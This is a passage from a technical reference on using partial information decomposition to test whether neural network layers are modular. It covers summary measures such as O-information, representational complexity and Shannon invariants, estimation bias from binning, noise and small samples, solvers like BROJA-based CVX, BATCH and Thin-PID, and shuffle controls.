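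Requiring low redundancy is harder to justify than the other two requirements. Correlated inputs can make unconnected parts redundant, and a network may contain a perfectly separable backup copy of a module. High redundancy therefore doesn't prove that the network isn't modular, and it would be better to report it as a separate finding.

The last column of the table relates the criterion to double dissociation, an older criterion from neuroscience. It is met when damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. If we treat the two target bits as two functions, specialised parts meet it. Duplicated and integrated parts don't, because removing a duplicated part impairs neither function and removing an integrated part impairs both.

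In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied this standard to recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks with no computational requirements in common, setting the activity of one part at a time to zero. In networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at both extremes, their index of double dissociation was 0.00 when the parts were groups of neurons selected for their response to each task. It rose to 0.37 when the parts were perpendicular sets of directions in activation space, and to 0.47 when the directions didn't have to be perpendicular. In networks with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, the index was 0.59 even for groups of neurons.

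The search that found these directions trained each set to be sufficient for its own task, so the result shows that one separation exists but does not rule out others. It still means that a lack of specialised neurons is only weak evidence that a network has no specialised parts.

XOR-KEEP passes the stricter PID criterion when the target is the whole next state, because each node has one unique bit. But it fails the removal test when producing A′ and producing B′ are treated as two functions. Setting A to zero impairs only A′, while setting B to zero impairs both, so there is no double dissociation. GET-GET also passes the PID criterion, and it passes the removal test because removing either node impairs only the other node's next value.

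We can correct both errors by scoring the futures separately and requiring the unique information about A′ to come from A and the unique information about B′ to come from B. Only KEEP-KEEP meets both conditions. To apply this test to a feedforward network, we must also divide the next layer into groups and decide which group continues which part.

Even this version can't detect the two separate modules behind an XOR output if that output is the only target. Neither module has any unique information about the output. Removing either module destroys the output, and a double dissociation is impossible with only one function to observe. The separation can be detected only when the targets include what each module computes before the final unit combines the results.

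## Measuring systems with many parts

PID has four terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and over 7.8 million for six. A layer of a trained network may have hundreds of units, each of which could be treated as a separate source. Most researchers therefore calculate a summary instead of the full decomposition, and each summary leaves out information that a modularity test might need.

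### Why the number of terms grows

Three units form seven groups: three single units, three pairs and the whole set. *Shannon invariants* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) explains the terms of PID by asking which of these groups provide a given piece of information. If a group provides it, so does every larger group that includes those units, and the whole set always provides it. Exactly 18 patterns of yes and no answers follow these rules, and each is one PID term.

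The usual notation labels each piece of information with the smallest groups of units that provide it. For example, {1,2}{3} is information available from unit 3 alone, or from units 1 and 2 together, but not from unit 1 or unit 2 alone. In a circuit constructed for this report, s and k are independent fair bits, and the target is s. Unit 1 holds s XOR k, unit 2 holds k and unit 3 holds s. Recovering s from units 1 and 2 requires both of their bits, while unit 3 already holds s, so the whole bit of information about the target belongs to {1,2}{3}.

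This term is neither pure synergy nor pure redundancy. Williams and Beer describe the terms in general as redundancy between synergies. To calculate this one, we need four redundancies, where R(…) is the redundancy between the listed groups:

```
{1,2}{3} = R({1,2},{3}) − R({1},{3}) − R({2},{3}) + R({1},{2},{3})
```

The first redundancy on the right also includes information that unit 1 or unit 2 shares with unit 3 on its own, so we subtract it. The final redundancy adds back what we subtracted twice. In the example, units 1 and 2 provide no information separately, so the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 bit.

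Ordinary mutual information leaves most of the terms in a partial information decomposition undetermined. For five units, the decomposition has 7,579 terms, but there are only 31 mutual informations with the target, one for each group of units. The number of terms follows the Dedekind numbers, a sequence in combinatorics that is known only up to its ninth member, according to *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024).

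*The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) gives a formula for the plus and minus signs in equations like the one above, so researchers don't have to solve a separate equation for every term. This makes it easier to calculate a few terms, but researchers still have to know which ones to calculate. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources.

*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that Williams and Beer's decomposition with three sources cannot both satisfy the identity property and keep all its terms nonnegative, so faster computers would not remove this conflict.

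### Grouping the units into two parts

The simplest workaround is to divide the units into two parts and treat each part as a single source. The score is then the two-part synergy, which is the total information minus the parts' union information. For three units, dividing them into {1,2} and {3} sorts the 18 terms into four totals. The counts below were worked out for this reference and apply to any redundancy measure that can treat a group as one source.

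| Term for two parts | Number of three-unit terms it adds up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 4 | {1,2}{3} |
| Unique to {1,2} | 9 | {1,2} |
| Unique to {3} | 1 | {3} |
| Synergy | 4 | {1,3} |

The four synergy terms are {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,3}{2,3} and {1,2,3}. They contain exactly the information that requires reading units from both parts, which is what a modularity test needs to measure. Synergy between units 1 and 2 now counts as unique to their part, as it should if they form a module.

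Grouping units into parts doesn't show how the units inside each part work together, although one can divide each part again and repeat the test. It also requires proposing a division or searching through many, and a search for the lowest synergy can simply separate a spare unit from the rest. Grouping reduces the number of terms, but the probabilities are still hard to estimate when the parts are large. For example, ten neurons with eight activity levels each have more than a billion possible joint states.

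### Averaging over pairs

A researcher without a division in mind can keep single units as the parts, decompose only two at a time, and average the results:

```
mean pairwise synergy = [ 2 / (n(n−1)) ] × Σ S(X_i, X_j; Y)      (sum over all pairs)
```

A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, which is manageable. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used pairs of attention heads for the same reason.

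However, this method misses three-way parity. In the Parity circuit, no two units provide any information about the target, so the average is zero, although the three units together have 1 bit of synergy. Averaging over triplets would detect it but would miss the parity of four bits, and would require measuring about 166 million triplets for 1,000 units.

Pairwise scores can also be too high. In the circuit whose units hold s XOR k, k and s, the first two units have 1 bit of synergy as a pair, although the third unit alone provides s. Ehrlich and colleagues raise both problems as objections to analysing a small sample of a layer's units. A sample misses combinations that involve more units than it contains, and information that looks synergistic within it may be available from a single unit outside it. The result from a sample is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound for the whole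 layer.

Averaging the pairwise scores also discards their most useful information, which is which pairs have synergy. In the four-unit circuit with the target (a₁ XOR a₂, b₁ XOR b₂), the pairs (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) each have 1 bit of synergy and the other four pairs have none, so the average is 1/3. The circuit with s XOR k, k and s has the same average. A table of the individual scores would reveal the two modules in the four-unit circuit, because a₁ has synergy only with a₂, and b₁ only with b₂. Looking for clusters in such a table is therefore more promising than averaging it, although the table would not show parity of three or more bits.

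### O-information

The O-information is one number for a whole set of variables, positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, define it as the difference between two measures of how strongly n variables, together called X, depend on each other:

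```
total correlation      = Σ H(X_i) − H(X)
dual total correlation = H(X) − Σ H(X_i | all the others)
O-information          = total correlation − dual total correlation
```

The total correlation is the multi-information when each part is a single variable. The dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the sum of each variable's entropy given all the others, so it measures the randomness that two or more variables share.

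The variables in the XOR circuit are A, B and the target Y. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, and their joint entropy is 2 bits because any two determine the third. The total correlation is therefore 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Knowing any two variables leaves no entropy in the third, so the dual total correlation is 2 − 0 = 2 bits and the O-information is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. Three copies of one fair bit have a joint entropy of 1 bit. Their total correlation is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, their dual total correlation is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and their O-information is 2 − 1 = +1 bit.

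| System | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Triple copy | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| XOR and an independent triple copy | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three independent pairs of duplicated bits | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Rosas and colleagues prove that O-information is additive across independent systems, so the XOR circuit and the triple copy together score 0. The XOR circuit still has its full bit of synergy, but the redundancy in the copies cancels it. An O-information near zero therefore doesn't rule out synergy.

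The table's last row, added for this reference, shows that reporting the two correlations separately doesn't help either. Its six variables depend on each other only in pairs, with no synergy, yet the values are the same as in the row above. Calculating the O-information of smaller sets would distinguish the two systems, since the XOR triple on its own scores −1, but the researcher would have to find that triple.

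The O-information distinguishes the two four-variable systems that interaction information does not. It is −2 for three bits with their parity and +2 for four copies of one bit. Computing it for n variables requires only 2n + 1 entropies, or 201 for 100 variables, although estimates from limited data can be biased.

A further limitation is that the O-information has no target. One can include the target in the set, as in the XOR example, but the score then also counts dependencies among the units that have nothing to do with it. Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar (2024), in *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence*, compare the O-information with the redundancy-synergy index, which does have a target:

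```
redundancy-synergy index = Σ I(X_i;Y) − I(X;Y)
```

For two units and a target, both scores equal the co-information. With more units, they can differ. If three units copy the same bit, and that bit is unrelated to the target, the O-information of the units and target is +1, while the index is 0. The index is better for questions about a particular output, but it is also a net score, so redundancy can still cancel synergy.

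### Representational complexity

Ehrlich and colleagues avoid this cancellation with representational complexity, the average number of units that one must read together to obtain a piece of information about the target. They give each PID term a degree of synergy, m, which is the size of the smallest group that provides it. The term {1,2} has m = 2, while {1,2}{3} has m = 1 because unit 3 is enough. The average weights each term by its share of the total information:

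```
C = Σ (term × m) / I(X;Y)
```

Representational complexity, C, is 1 when single units provide all the information and n when one needs all n units to learn anything. Three-unit parity therefore has C = 3 under any redundancy measure without negative terms, so C detects the three-way combination that averaging over pairs misses.

For two units, only the synergy term has m = 2, so the formula becomes C = 1 + S/I(X;Y). C therefore depends on the choice of redundancy measure as much as synergy does. For two units that hold two separate target bits, C is 1 with BROJA, 1.21 with shared exclusions and 1.5 with MMI. Ehrlich and colleagues use shared exclusions, which also keeps C for XOR below the maximum of 2. They report 1.89 when each input is a neuron with eight activity levels. For XOR of two ordinary bits, the synergy is 0.415 bits, so C is only 1.415.

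Calculating C requires every term of the decomposition, so Ehrlich and colleagues apply it directly to layers of at most five neurons. For larger layers, they combine neurons into groups of d and treat each group as one source. They prove that the grouped value limits the true one:

```
C(groups) ≤ C(single neurons) ≤ d × C(groups)
```

If ten neurons form five pairs with a grouped value of 1.2, the true value lies between 1.2 and 2.4. But if 100 neurons form five groups of 20 with the same grouped value, the true value lies between 1.2 and 24, a range too wide to be of much use. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that the limits become too loose to be practical for large networks.

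Even an exact value doesn't show where a network divides. The four-unit circuit of two separate XORs and the earlier DoubleXor circuit, in which two XORs share a unit, both have C = 2 under a measure that treats separate bits as different, because each target bit requires two units. The first circuit divides cleanly into two modules, while every division of DoubleXor leaves at least 1 bit of synergy.

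### Shannon invariants

Gutknecht and colleagues describe two averages that require no redundancy measure. They call these averages Shannon invariants because their values depend only on Shannon entropies and are the same for every version of PID.

The degree of redundancy of a term is the number of single units that provide it. Its degree of vulnerability is the number of units whose individual loss would make it unavailable. For {1,2}{3}, the degree of redundancy is 1, because only unit 3 provides the information alone. The degree of vulnerability is 0, because the information survives the loss of any one unit. The averages over all terms, weighted by their share of the information, are

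```
average degree of redundancy    = Σ I(X_i;Y) / I(X;Y)
average degree of vulnerability = Σ I(X_i;Y | all other units) / I(X;Y)
```

Adding up the units' separate mutual informations counts each term once for every unit that provides it, so the sum gives each term the right weight even if its size is unknown. Adding up the conditional mutual informations does the same for vulnerability, counting each term once for every unit whose removal would eliminate it.

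In the XOR circuit, neither unit provides any information alone, so the average degree of redundancy is (0 + 0)/1 = 0. Each unit adds 1 bit once the other is known, so the average degree of vulnerability is (1 + 1)/1 = 2. With the duplicated bit, each unit provides the whole bit alone, so the redundancy is (1 + 1)/1 = 2. Neither unit adds anything once the other is known, so the vulnerability is 0. The table also includes some of the earlier circuits, with all values calculated for this reference.

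| Circuit | Average degree of redundancy | Average degree of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 2 |
| Duplicated bit | 2 | 0 |
| Two separate bits | 1 | 1 |
| Shared bit plus XOR | 1 | 1 |
| Three units with encrypted copies and keys | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate XORs | 0 | 2 |
| DoubleXor | 0 | 2 |

With two sources, the averages always add up to 2, and each depends only on the co-information as a share of the total information. They therefore can't distinguish two separate bits from a shared bit plus XOR. The averages don't require choosing a redundancy measure, but for these two circuits that choice determines whether the parts look modular.

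With more sources, the averages can provide different information. In the circuit with encrypted copies and keys, both averages are zero. This is correct, because no single unit reveals the information and it survives the loss of any one unit.

If no PID term is negative, the averages also give lower bounds on synergy. The synergistic share, meaning the share of the information that no single unit provides, is at least 1 minus the average degree of redundancy. If that average is 0.3, at least 70% of the information is synergistic. An average degree of vulnerability v above 1 also implies synergy, with a share of at least (v − 1)/(n − 1) for n units. This bound is weak for large layers. With 100 units and v = 1.5, it is about 0.5%.

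Dead neurons don't change either average, which is an advantage over information beyond disjoint parts. But vulnerability is zero in any layer where every neuron is spare. Gutknecht and colleagues found zero vulnerability, up to numerical error, in every layer of an image-compressing network whose narrowest layer had 128 neurons.

### Choosing a summary

The two separate XORs and DoubleXor have the same representational complexity and the same Shannon invariants, but only one of them divides into modules, so a researcher still needs to compare particular groups of units to find out whether a layer has modules. These summaries describe how a layer stores information, and a change in them during training may be worth investigating. The Shannon invariants are a reasonable first check because they take little compute and need no redundancy measure. A table of pairwise scores can suggest divisions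 to test with the two-part score.

| Summary | Cost for n units | Needs a redundancy measure? | Can it locate a boundary between modules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part synergy | One two-source decomposition per division, with 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible divisions | Yes | Yes, by comparing divisions |
| Average over pairs | n(n − 1)/2 two-source decompositions | Yes | No, though the individual pair scores may suggest one |
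| O-information | 2n + 1 entropies, with the target counted as a unit if included | No | No, it describes the whole set |
| Representational complexity | Every term of the full decomposition, so about five units at most | Yes | No, it describes the whole layer |
| Shannon invariants | 4n + 3 entropies for both averages | No | No, they describe the whole layer |

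## Estimating synergy in high dimensions

We knew every probability in the small binary circuits above, but for a trained network, a researcher has to estimate the probabilities from recorded activity. The first problem is that the exact activity of a single neuron can reveal which input the network received. More recordings usually improve the probability estimates, but they don't solve this problem.

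### When one neuron identifies every input

Suppose we run a digit classifier on 10,000 images and record the activity of two neurons, A and B, to many decimal places. If no two images produce exactly the same activity in A, then A's activity identifies the image, and someone with a list of the images and activities could look up the label. Suppose the same is true of B. With the label as the target Y,

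```
I(A;Y) = I(B;Y) = I(A,B;Y) = H(Y)
```

The PID equations then give S = R − H(Y). Redundancy can't exceed H(Y) and synergy can't be negative, so R = H(Y) and S = 0. All the information is redundant, even if the neurons respond to unrelated features of the images. Any two parts that contain such neurons get the same score, so every division of the network looks equally good. More images don't help, because each new image produces its own value too. (A ReLU unit that outputs zero for many images doesn't identify them, but a group of such units often does.)

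Researchers avoid this problem by sorting activities into bins or by adding random noise. Both methods remove fine detail, and the amount they remove affects the synergy. In an example constructed for this reference, x and z are independent fair bits. Part A has activity x + 0.01z, part B has activity z + 0.01x, and the target is x XOR z.

| Bin width | Total information | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
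| 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the narrowest bins, A's four possible values (0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01) fall into different bins, so A reveals both x and z, and so does B. With bins of width 0.5, A reveals only x and B reveals only z, as in the XOR circuit. With the widest bins, neither part reveals anything. Bins of width 0.5 probably describe the network best, because a later unit would need very large weights to distinguish 0 from 0.01. But this is a judgement about what later units can distinguish, and we can't make it from the recorded activities alone.

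Noise has a similar effect. Let A and B be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let the target be their sum plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. BROJA and MMI agree here because the target is a single Gaussian number. Neither part has unique information, so the synergy is what A adds once B is known:

```
S = ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²)
```

The synergy is 3.3 bits if σ is 0.1, 6.6 bits if σ is 0.01 and 10 bits if σ is 0.001. So a researcher who adds the noise only to keep the information finite also sets the size of the synergy. In their 2024 paper on continuous variables, Ehrlich and colleagues also note that the noise level strongly affects the values in their examples, but not the qualitative pattern.

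### The debate over information in deterministic networks

This problem first became prominent in a debate about ordinary mutual information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) binned the activity of hidden layers and plotted how much information each layer had about the input and the label during training. As Ehrlich et al. (2022) recount, Saxe et al. (2019) and Goldfeld et al. (2019) showed that the plotted values were not the network's actual mutual information. A deterministic network almost always produces different activities for different inputs. The true mutual information is therefore infinite for continuous inputs and constant for a finite set of inputs, where it equals the entropy of the inputs or labels. At best, the binned values measured how closely the network's responses clustered. The same objection applies to a synergy score computed from activities that a researcher bins afterwards.

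Goldfeld and colleagues responded by adding Gaussian noise to every activation. Ehrlich and colleagues instead quantised their networks during both training and analysis, so each neuron could take only four or eight values. The rounding is then part of the network's computation. This restores the data processing inequality, the rule that a later layer can't have more information about the input than the earlier layer it depends on.

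Binning recorded activations can break this rule. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 or 0.01 with equal probability, and the next layer multiplies its output by 100. With bins of width 0.5, the first layer appears to have no information and the second appears to have one bit. In a quantised network with the same levels, the second layer would receive only the rounded value, so it would have no information either.

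The drawback is that the results describe a quantised network. Such a network can still be accurate. Ehrlich and colleagues' digit classifier, with eight levels per neuron, averaged 95.1% accuracy on test images. In a larger image classifier, however, they quantised only the last layers, whose tanh units have a limited range. A ReLU unit has no maximum output, which makes it hard to choose a fixed set of levels.

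Quantisation also helps only with small parts. A neuron with eight levels has at most 3 bits of entropy, so it can't determine a label with ten equally common values, which has 3.3 bits. But six such neurons have 262,144 joint states, enough to give each of 60,000 images its own code. Two six-neuron parts could then be completely redundant, like the two continuous neurons above.

### Is the training set the whole population?

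The plug-in estimate computes information directly from observed frequencies. One argument for using it is that the training set contains every input the network learned from, so the frequencies in it are the true probabilities and the estimate has no sampling error. Ehrlich and colleagues take this view of training images, but they treat test images as a finite sample from a potentially endless supply of handwriting and warn that estimates from them may be biased.

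The argument is correct if the question is how a network stores its training set, but it doesn't remove the problem of unique codes. If each part gives every training image its own state, the exact synergy on that population is trivially zero.

The argument is also weaker if we want to know how the network processes inputs of a certain kind. Suppose a group of neurons has a different binned state for each of 1,000 training images, assigned at random regardless of label. The group's state then determines the label exactly on those images, but it may be useless for predicting the label of a new image, which may produce a state that never occurred before.

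This difference mattered in an experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, who trained digit classifiers on randomly assigned labels, so the networks could only memorise them. Representational complexity, their measure of how many neurons one must read together, peaked at around epoch 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). It then fell on the training images but remained much higher on the test images. An exact calculation on the training set would therefore have been a poor guide to how the networks represented other images.

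If training alters the images at random, for example by cropping or rotating them, the population includes every altered version. Rerunning a language model on its entire training set is rarely practical, so a researcher has to work with a sample. Modularity is usually a claim about how a network works on a type of input, so it is safer to treat the recorded inputs as a sample and check the result on other inputs.

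### False synergy from too little data

With a sample, the plug-in estimate is too high on average when two variables are independent, because random differences in the counts look like a relationship. For independent variables with Kx and Ky possible values and N samples, 2N ln 2 times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1). The average false information is therefore

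```
bias ≈ (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) / (2N ln 2)
```

For example, two single-neuron parts might have ten equally common bins each, with a label that has ten equally common classes and 10,000 images. If the neurons are independent of each other and of the label, the formula gives 81/13,863 = 0.006 bits of false information for each neuron. The pair has 100 joint states, so its false information is 891/13,863 = 0.064 bits. Subtracting the two neurons' separate information from the pair's leaves 0.05 bits of false synergy.

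With two neurons per part there are 10,000 joint states, and the formula gives 6.5 bits of false information. This is impossible because the label has an entropy of only 3.3 bits. The formula is an approximation for cases with many samples per state, and here each state has only one on average.

We calculated the expected values directly for this reference, approximating the number of images in each state with a Poisson distribution. The synergy range covers every redundancy measure that keeps all four PID amounts nonnegative, and MMI gives the highest value in that range.

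| Neurons per part | False information in each part | False information in both together | Range of false synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 2.59 | 2.46 to 2.53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.31 | 1.81 to 2.56 |
| 4 | 2.59 | 3.32 | 0 to 0.73 |
| 5 | 3.23 | 3.32 | 0 to 0.09 |

None of these neurons has any relationship to the label. With two neurons per part, each part has 100 states with about 100 images in each, so the estimate of each part's information about the label is still accurate. But many joint states contain only one image, so they seem to determine the label, and nearly all the false information counts as synergy. With five neurons per part, most images have their own state in each part, so either part alone seems to determine the label, and almost all the false information counts as redundancy.

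Sampling error can therefore make unrelated parts look inseparable or perfectly modular, depending on their size. Subtracting the predicted bias works in the table's first row but not in the second, where the predicted bias is larger than the estimate. Reducing the predicted bias in the joint information to 0.01 bits would take about 6.5 million images with two neurons per part and about 650 million with three.

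### Solvers for discrete variables

For discrete variables, BROJA finds the lowest joint information by solving a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng et al., 2023) gives a solver called CVX that represents the joint distribution as a three-dimensional table of probabilities. It handles up to about 100 possible values per variable, or a table of a million entries, so a part could be two neurons with ten bins each or six neurons with two bins each. CVX gives the exact answer for the probabilities it receives, and it reproduced the known values for AND, OR and XOR.

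*MaxEnt3D_Pid* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) extends this approach to three sources. The software solves one optimization problem for all three sources together and one for each pair. It also reports how far each solution is from satisfying the conditions for an optimum, and corrects poor solutions by fitting them to the PID equations. These steps address only numerical errors. If the input probabilities are estimated from too few images, even an accurate solution will contain the false synergy shown in the table above.

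When each of the two parts is a single number, collecting enough data is feasible. Liang and colleagues tested CVX on a million points from two Gaussian clusters, with 50 bins for each coordinate and a label with two values. The bias formula gives only about 0.002 bits of false joint information in that case.

### Gaussian estimators

For two parts of 100 neurons each, ten bins per neuron would produce 10²⁰⁰ joint states. A Gaussian model replaces the table of joint states with means and covariances. The first-order bias for independent variables then depends on their dimensions, dX and dY, instead of their numbers of states, Kx and Ky, and becomes dX·dY/(2N ln 2). With a ten-dimensional target and 10,000 samples, this bias produces only about 0.07 bits of false MMI synergy between the two parts.

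*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for recordings of brain activity that estimates BROJA by searching only over Gaussian distributions. The method keeps the covariances between each part and the target fixed, and adjusts the covariances between the two parts until their joint information about the target is as low as possible. The number of quantities to adjust grows with the square of the number of neurons instead of exponentially.

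Venkatesh and colleagues' test cases include a Gaussian counterpart of the encrypted message. Part B is random noise with a very large variance, and part A is the target plus that noise. Each part alone provides almost no information about the target, but subtracting B from A recovers it. Because BROJA's amounts add up across independent systems, Venkatesh and colleagues could also combine simple cases like this into larger ones with known answers. Their method matched the correct values on these larger cases, while MMI did not.

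They also proposed and tested a correction for bias in PID estimates, a problem they believe nobody had examined before. The correction addresses sampling error, but not errors from using the wrong model. A Gaussian model misses synergy that doesn't appear in the covariances, as in the XOR circuit. The method also assumes that neither part has a deterministic relationship with the target, because that would make the information infinite. For a deterministic network, the result therefore again depends on the added noise.

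Searching only among Gaussian distributions might miss a lower joint information, which would make the synergy estimate too low. Venkatesh and colleagues conjectured that this doesn't happen when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, proved a stronger result that needs only each part's relation to the target to be Gaussian. They replace any distribution that BROJA considers with a Gaussian one that has the same means and covariances. This preserves each part's relation to the target and leaves at least as much uncertainty about the target once both parts are known, so the joint information can't be higher. A search among Gaussian distributions can therefore still reach the lowest joint information.

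Their algorithm, Thin-PID, is also faster than the earlier method. The matrix decomposition in each step takes time proportional to the cube of the smaller part's dimension, rather than the cube of the sum of the two parts' dimensions.

### Flow-based methods

Zhao and colleagues handle non-Gaussian data with normalising flows, which are neural networks that compute reversible functions. Their method, Flow-PID, trains one flow for each part and one for the target, so that each part's relation to the target becomes approximately Gaussian. Reversible functions preserve information, so Thin-PID can decompose the transformed variables.

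Suitable flows may not exist. In a simple example constructed for this reference, a part's activity X is symmetric around zero and the target is X² plus noise. The relationship is U-shaped, because the target tends to be high when X is very low or very high. In a Gaussian pair, the typical value of one variable can only rise, fall or stay constant as the other increases. Continuous reversible functions of single numbers either preserve order or reverse it, so they can't turn the U-shape into a Gaussian relationship.

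Even if both pairs are exactly Gaussian, calculating the total information from covariances can miss synergy. Let A, B and Z be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0, and let the target be |Z| if A and B have the same sign and −|Z| otherwise. The target is independent of A and of B, but together they determine its sign, which is one bit of synergy. All the covariances are zero, so the total information calculated from them is zero too. Separate flows don't fix this, because they can't create a correlation between independent variables. The total therefore needs its own estimate that doesn't assume joint normality.

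The proof that flows preserve information also assumes continuous variables. Class labels are not continuous, and neither are ReLU units that output exactly zero for many inputs. Flow-PID is promising for smooth activations with a continuous target, but it needs testing on other cases before anyone relies on it for an ordinary classifier.

### Nearest-neighbour estimation

Counting frequencies doesn't work for unrounded continuous data because almost every sample is unique. Ehrlich and colleagues instead estimate their shared-exclusions measure from the distances between samples. For each sample, their method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where a neighbour must be close in the target and in at least one of the two parts. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance in the target alone (n_Y) and in at least one part (n_AB):

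```
R = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_AB) + ψ(n_Y)]
```

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Dividing the result by ln 2 converts it to bits. If samples that are close in either part also tend to be close in the target, the two counts are small and the redundancy is high. Ehrlich and colleagues recommend a k of 2, 3 or 4. Larger values reduce random variation but blur fine detail.

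The method was applied to a simulated energy system, with 100,000 data points and single numbers such as temperature and wind speed as the sources. Parts of a neural network with hundreds of neurons have far more dimensions, and the estimates converge more slowly as the number of dimensions or the amount of information grows.

Multiplying one part's activity by ten can also change the estimated redundancy, even with unlimited data, because it changes which samples count as close. As explained earlier, we can rescale a ReLU unit without affecting the network's output, so two networks that compute the same function could get different scores unless the researcher standardises the activities first.

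An even greater concern for a modularity test is that the continuous measure would give two separate modules a high synergy score even if it were estimated perfectly. In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' examples, two independent Gaussian sources each supply their own component of the target, with a little noise. The result is 6.64 bits of redundancy, 6.64 bits of synergy and no unique information. The discrete version of this example, the two-bit copy, gives only 0.415 bits of synergy.

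### Learned estimators

Liang and colleagues' other estimator, BATCH, approximates BROJA by training neural networks. It trains a separate classifier for each part to predict the target. Another pair of networks then outputs a joint distribution for a batch of samples, and an algorithm repeatedly rescales this distribution until it matches the two classifiers' predictions. Training adjusts this second pair to maximise redundancy, which under BROJA is equivalent to minimising the joint information. The parts can be continuous and high-dimensional, but the target must have a finite number of values.

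If training stops before it reaches the minimum, the estimate of union information is too high, so the estimate of synergy is too low, provided that the total is estimated correctly. A poorly trained estimator can therefore make a network look more modular than it is.

Liang and colleagues tested both of their estimators on artificial data in which 50-dimensional hidden variables determined the sources and the label. The table shows their results for two of the datasets. In the first, the label depends only on a variable that both sources contain. In the second, it depends on two variables, one from each source.

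| Dataset | Quantity | Intended value | CVX | BATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared variable | Redundancy | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Shared variable | Synergy | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| One variable from each source | Redundancy | 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| One variable from each source | Synergy | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Both estimators correctly identified the largest term in each dataset, but they found only about a quarter of the intended synergy. The intended values may explain some of this gap. Liang and colleagues count all the information as synergy if the label depends on one variable from each source, but BROJA doesn't always do so, as the AND gate showed. They also approximate the total information from the accuracy of the best model. But the estimators also missed much of the total information in the shared-variable dataset, so the definition of synergy doesn't explain the whole gap. With errors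 of this size, a ranking of scores is more credible than the individual values.

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) used BATCH on 26 models that answer questions about images. The sources were the image and the text, and the target was the model's choice among two to four answers. For each set of questions, they trained the estimator on 1,500 to 3,246 samples and calculated the scores on 500 to 1,083 others. They reduced each source to the average of its tokens' vectors. To get the model's answer from one source alone, they replaced the other with random noise rather than training separate classifiers.

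This shortcut is practical, but it changes what the score means. In PID, the information an image provides alone depends on the model's average answer over the questions that could accompany it. The model's answer to an image paired with noise may differ greatly from this average, because noise isn't a question. So a high synergy score could partly reflect how the model behaves when an input is missing.

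### A limit on certifying large amounts of information

Neural networks can also estimate ordinary mutual information, and many of these methods, such as the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), give a lower bound on it. Zhao and colleagues point out that such methods don't directly give PID terms, because BROJA also has to search over joint distributions.

If a lower bound on mutual information has to be reliable for every possible distribution, the sample size limits how high it can go. Suppose we have 10,000 samples from a continuous distribution with a very large amount of mutual information. We could make a second distribution by drawing ten billion points from the first and giving each the same probability. If we draw 10,000 samples from the second distribution, the chance of getting any point twice is only about 0.5%, so we can't tell which distribution our samples came from.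 But the second distribution has an entropy of at most log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33 bits, and its mutual information can't exceed its entropy. A bound that is nearly always valid for both distributions therefore can't regularly exceed 33 bits. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so ten times as many samples raise it by less than 7 bits.

This limit matters when the target is a whole layer, whose hundreds of neurons may hold far more than 33 bits, but not when it is a ten-class label, which has only 3.3 bits of entropy. One can get around the limit by assuming a particular kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian, but then the result depends on that assumption.

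Lower bounds are also hard to use for synergy because synergy is the total information minus the union information. If the total is 10 bits and the union information is 9, the synergy is 1 bit. Lower bounds of 8 bits on the total and 5 bits on the union information would both be correct, but their difference is 3 bits. To be sure of a minimum amount of synergy, we need a lower bound on the total and an upper bound on the union information.

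### Controls

The simplest control is to shuffle the targets, so that each input gets the target value of another input chosen at random. This removes any real information about the target but keeps the sample size and the relationship between the parts. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much synergy the estimator gives when there is none. In the example with two neurons per part, it would reveal that the 2.5 bits are false.

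Subtracting the shuffled average from the real score isn't always a valid correction. If the parts really determine the label, the estimated total is already at its maximum, so sampling error can't have raised it by 2.5 bits. The shuffled scores are better used as a threshold that a real score should exceed. They can't confirm low synergy, though, because large parts with unique codes have a synergy of zero both before and after shuffling.

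A more specific control is to shuffle part B only among inputs with the same target value. This preserves each part's relation to the target but breaks any further connection between A and B. The result is one of the joint distributions that BROJA considers, so its information can't be lower than BROJA's minimum. With exact probabilities,

```
synergy ≥ I(A,B;Y) − information after shuffling B within each target value
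```

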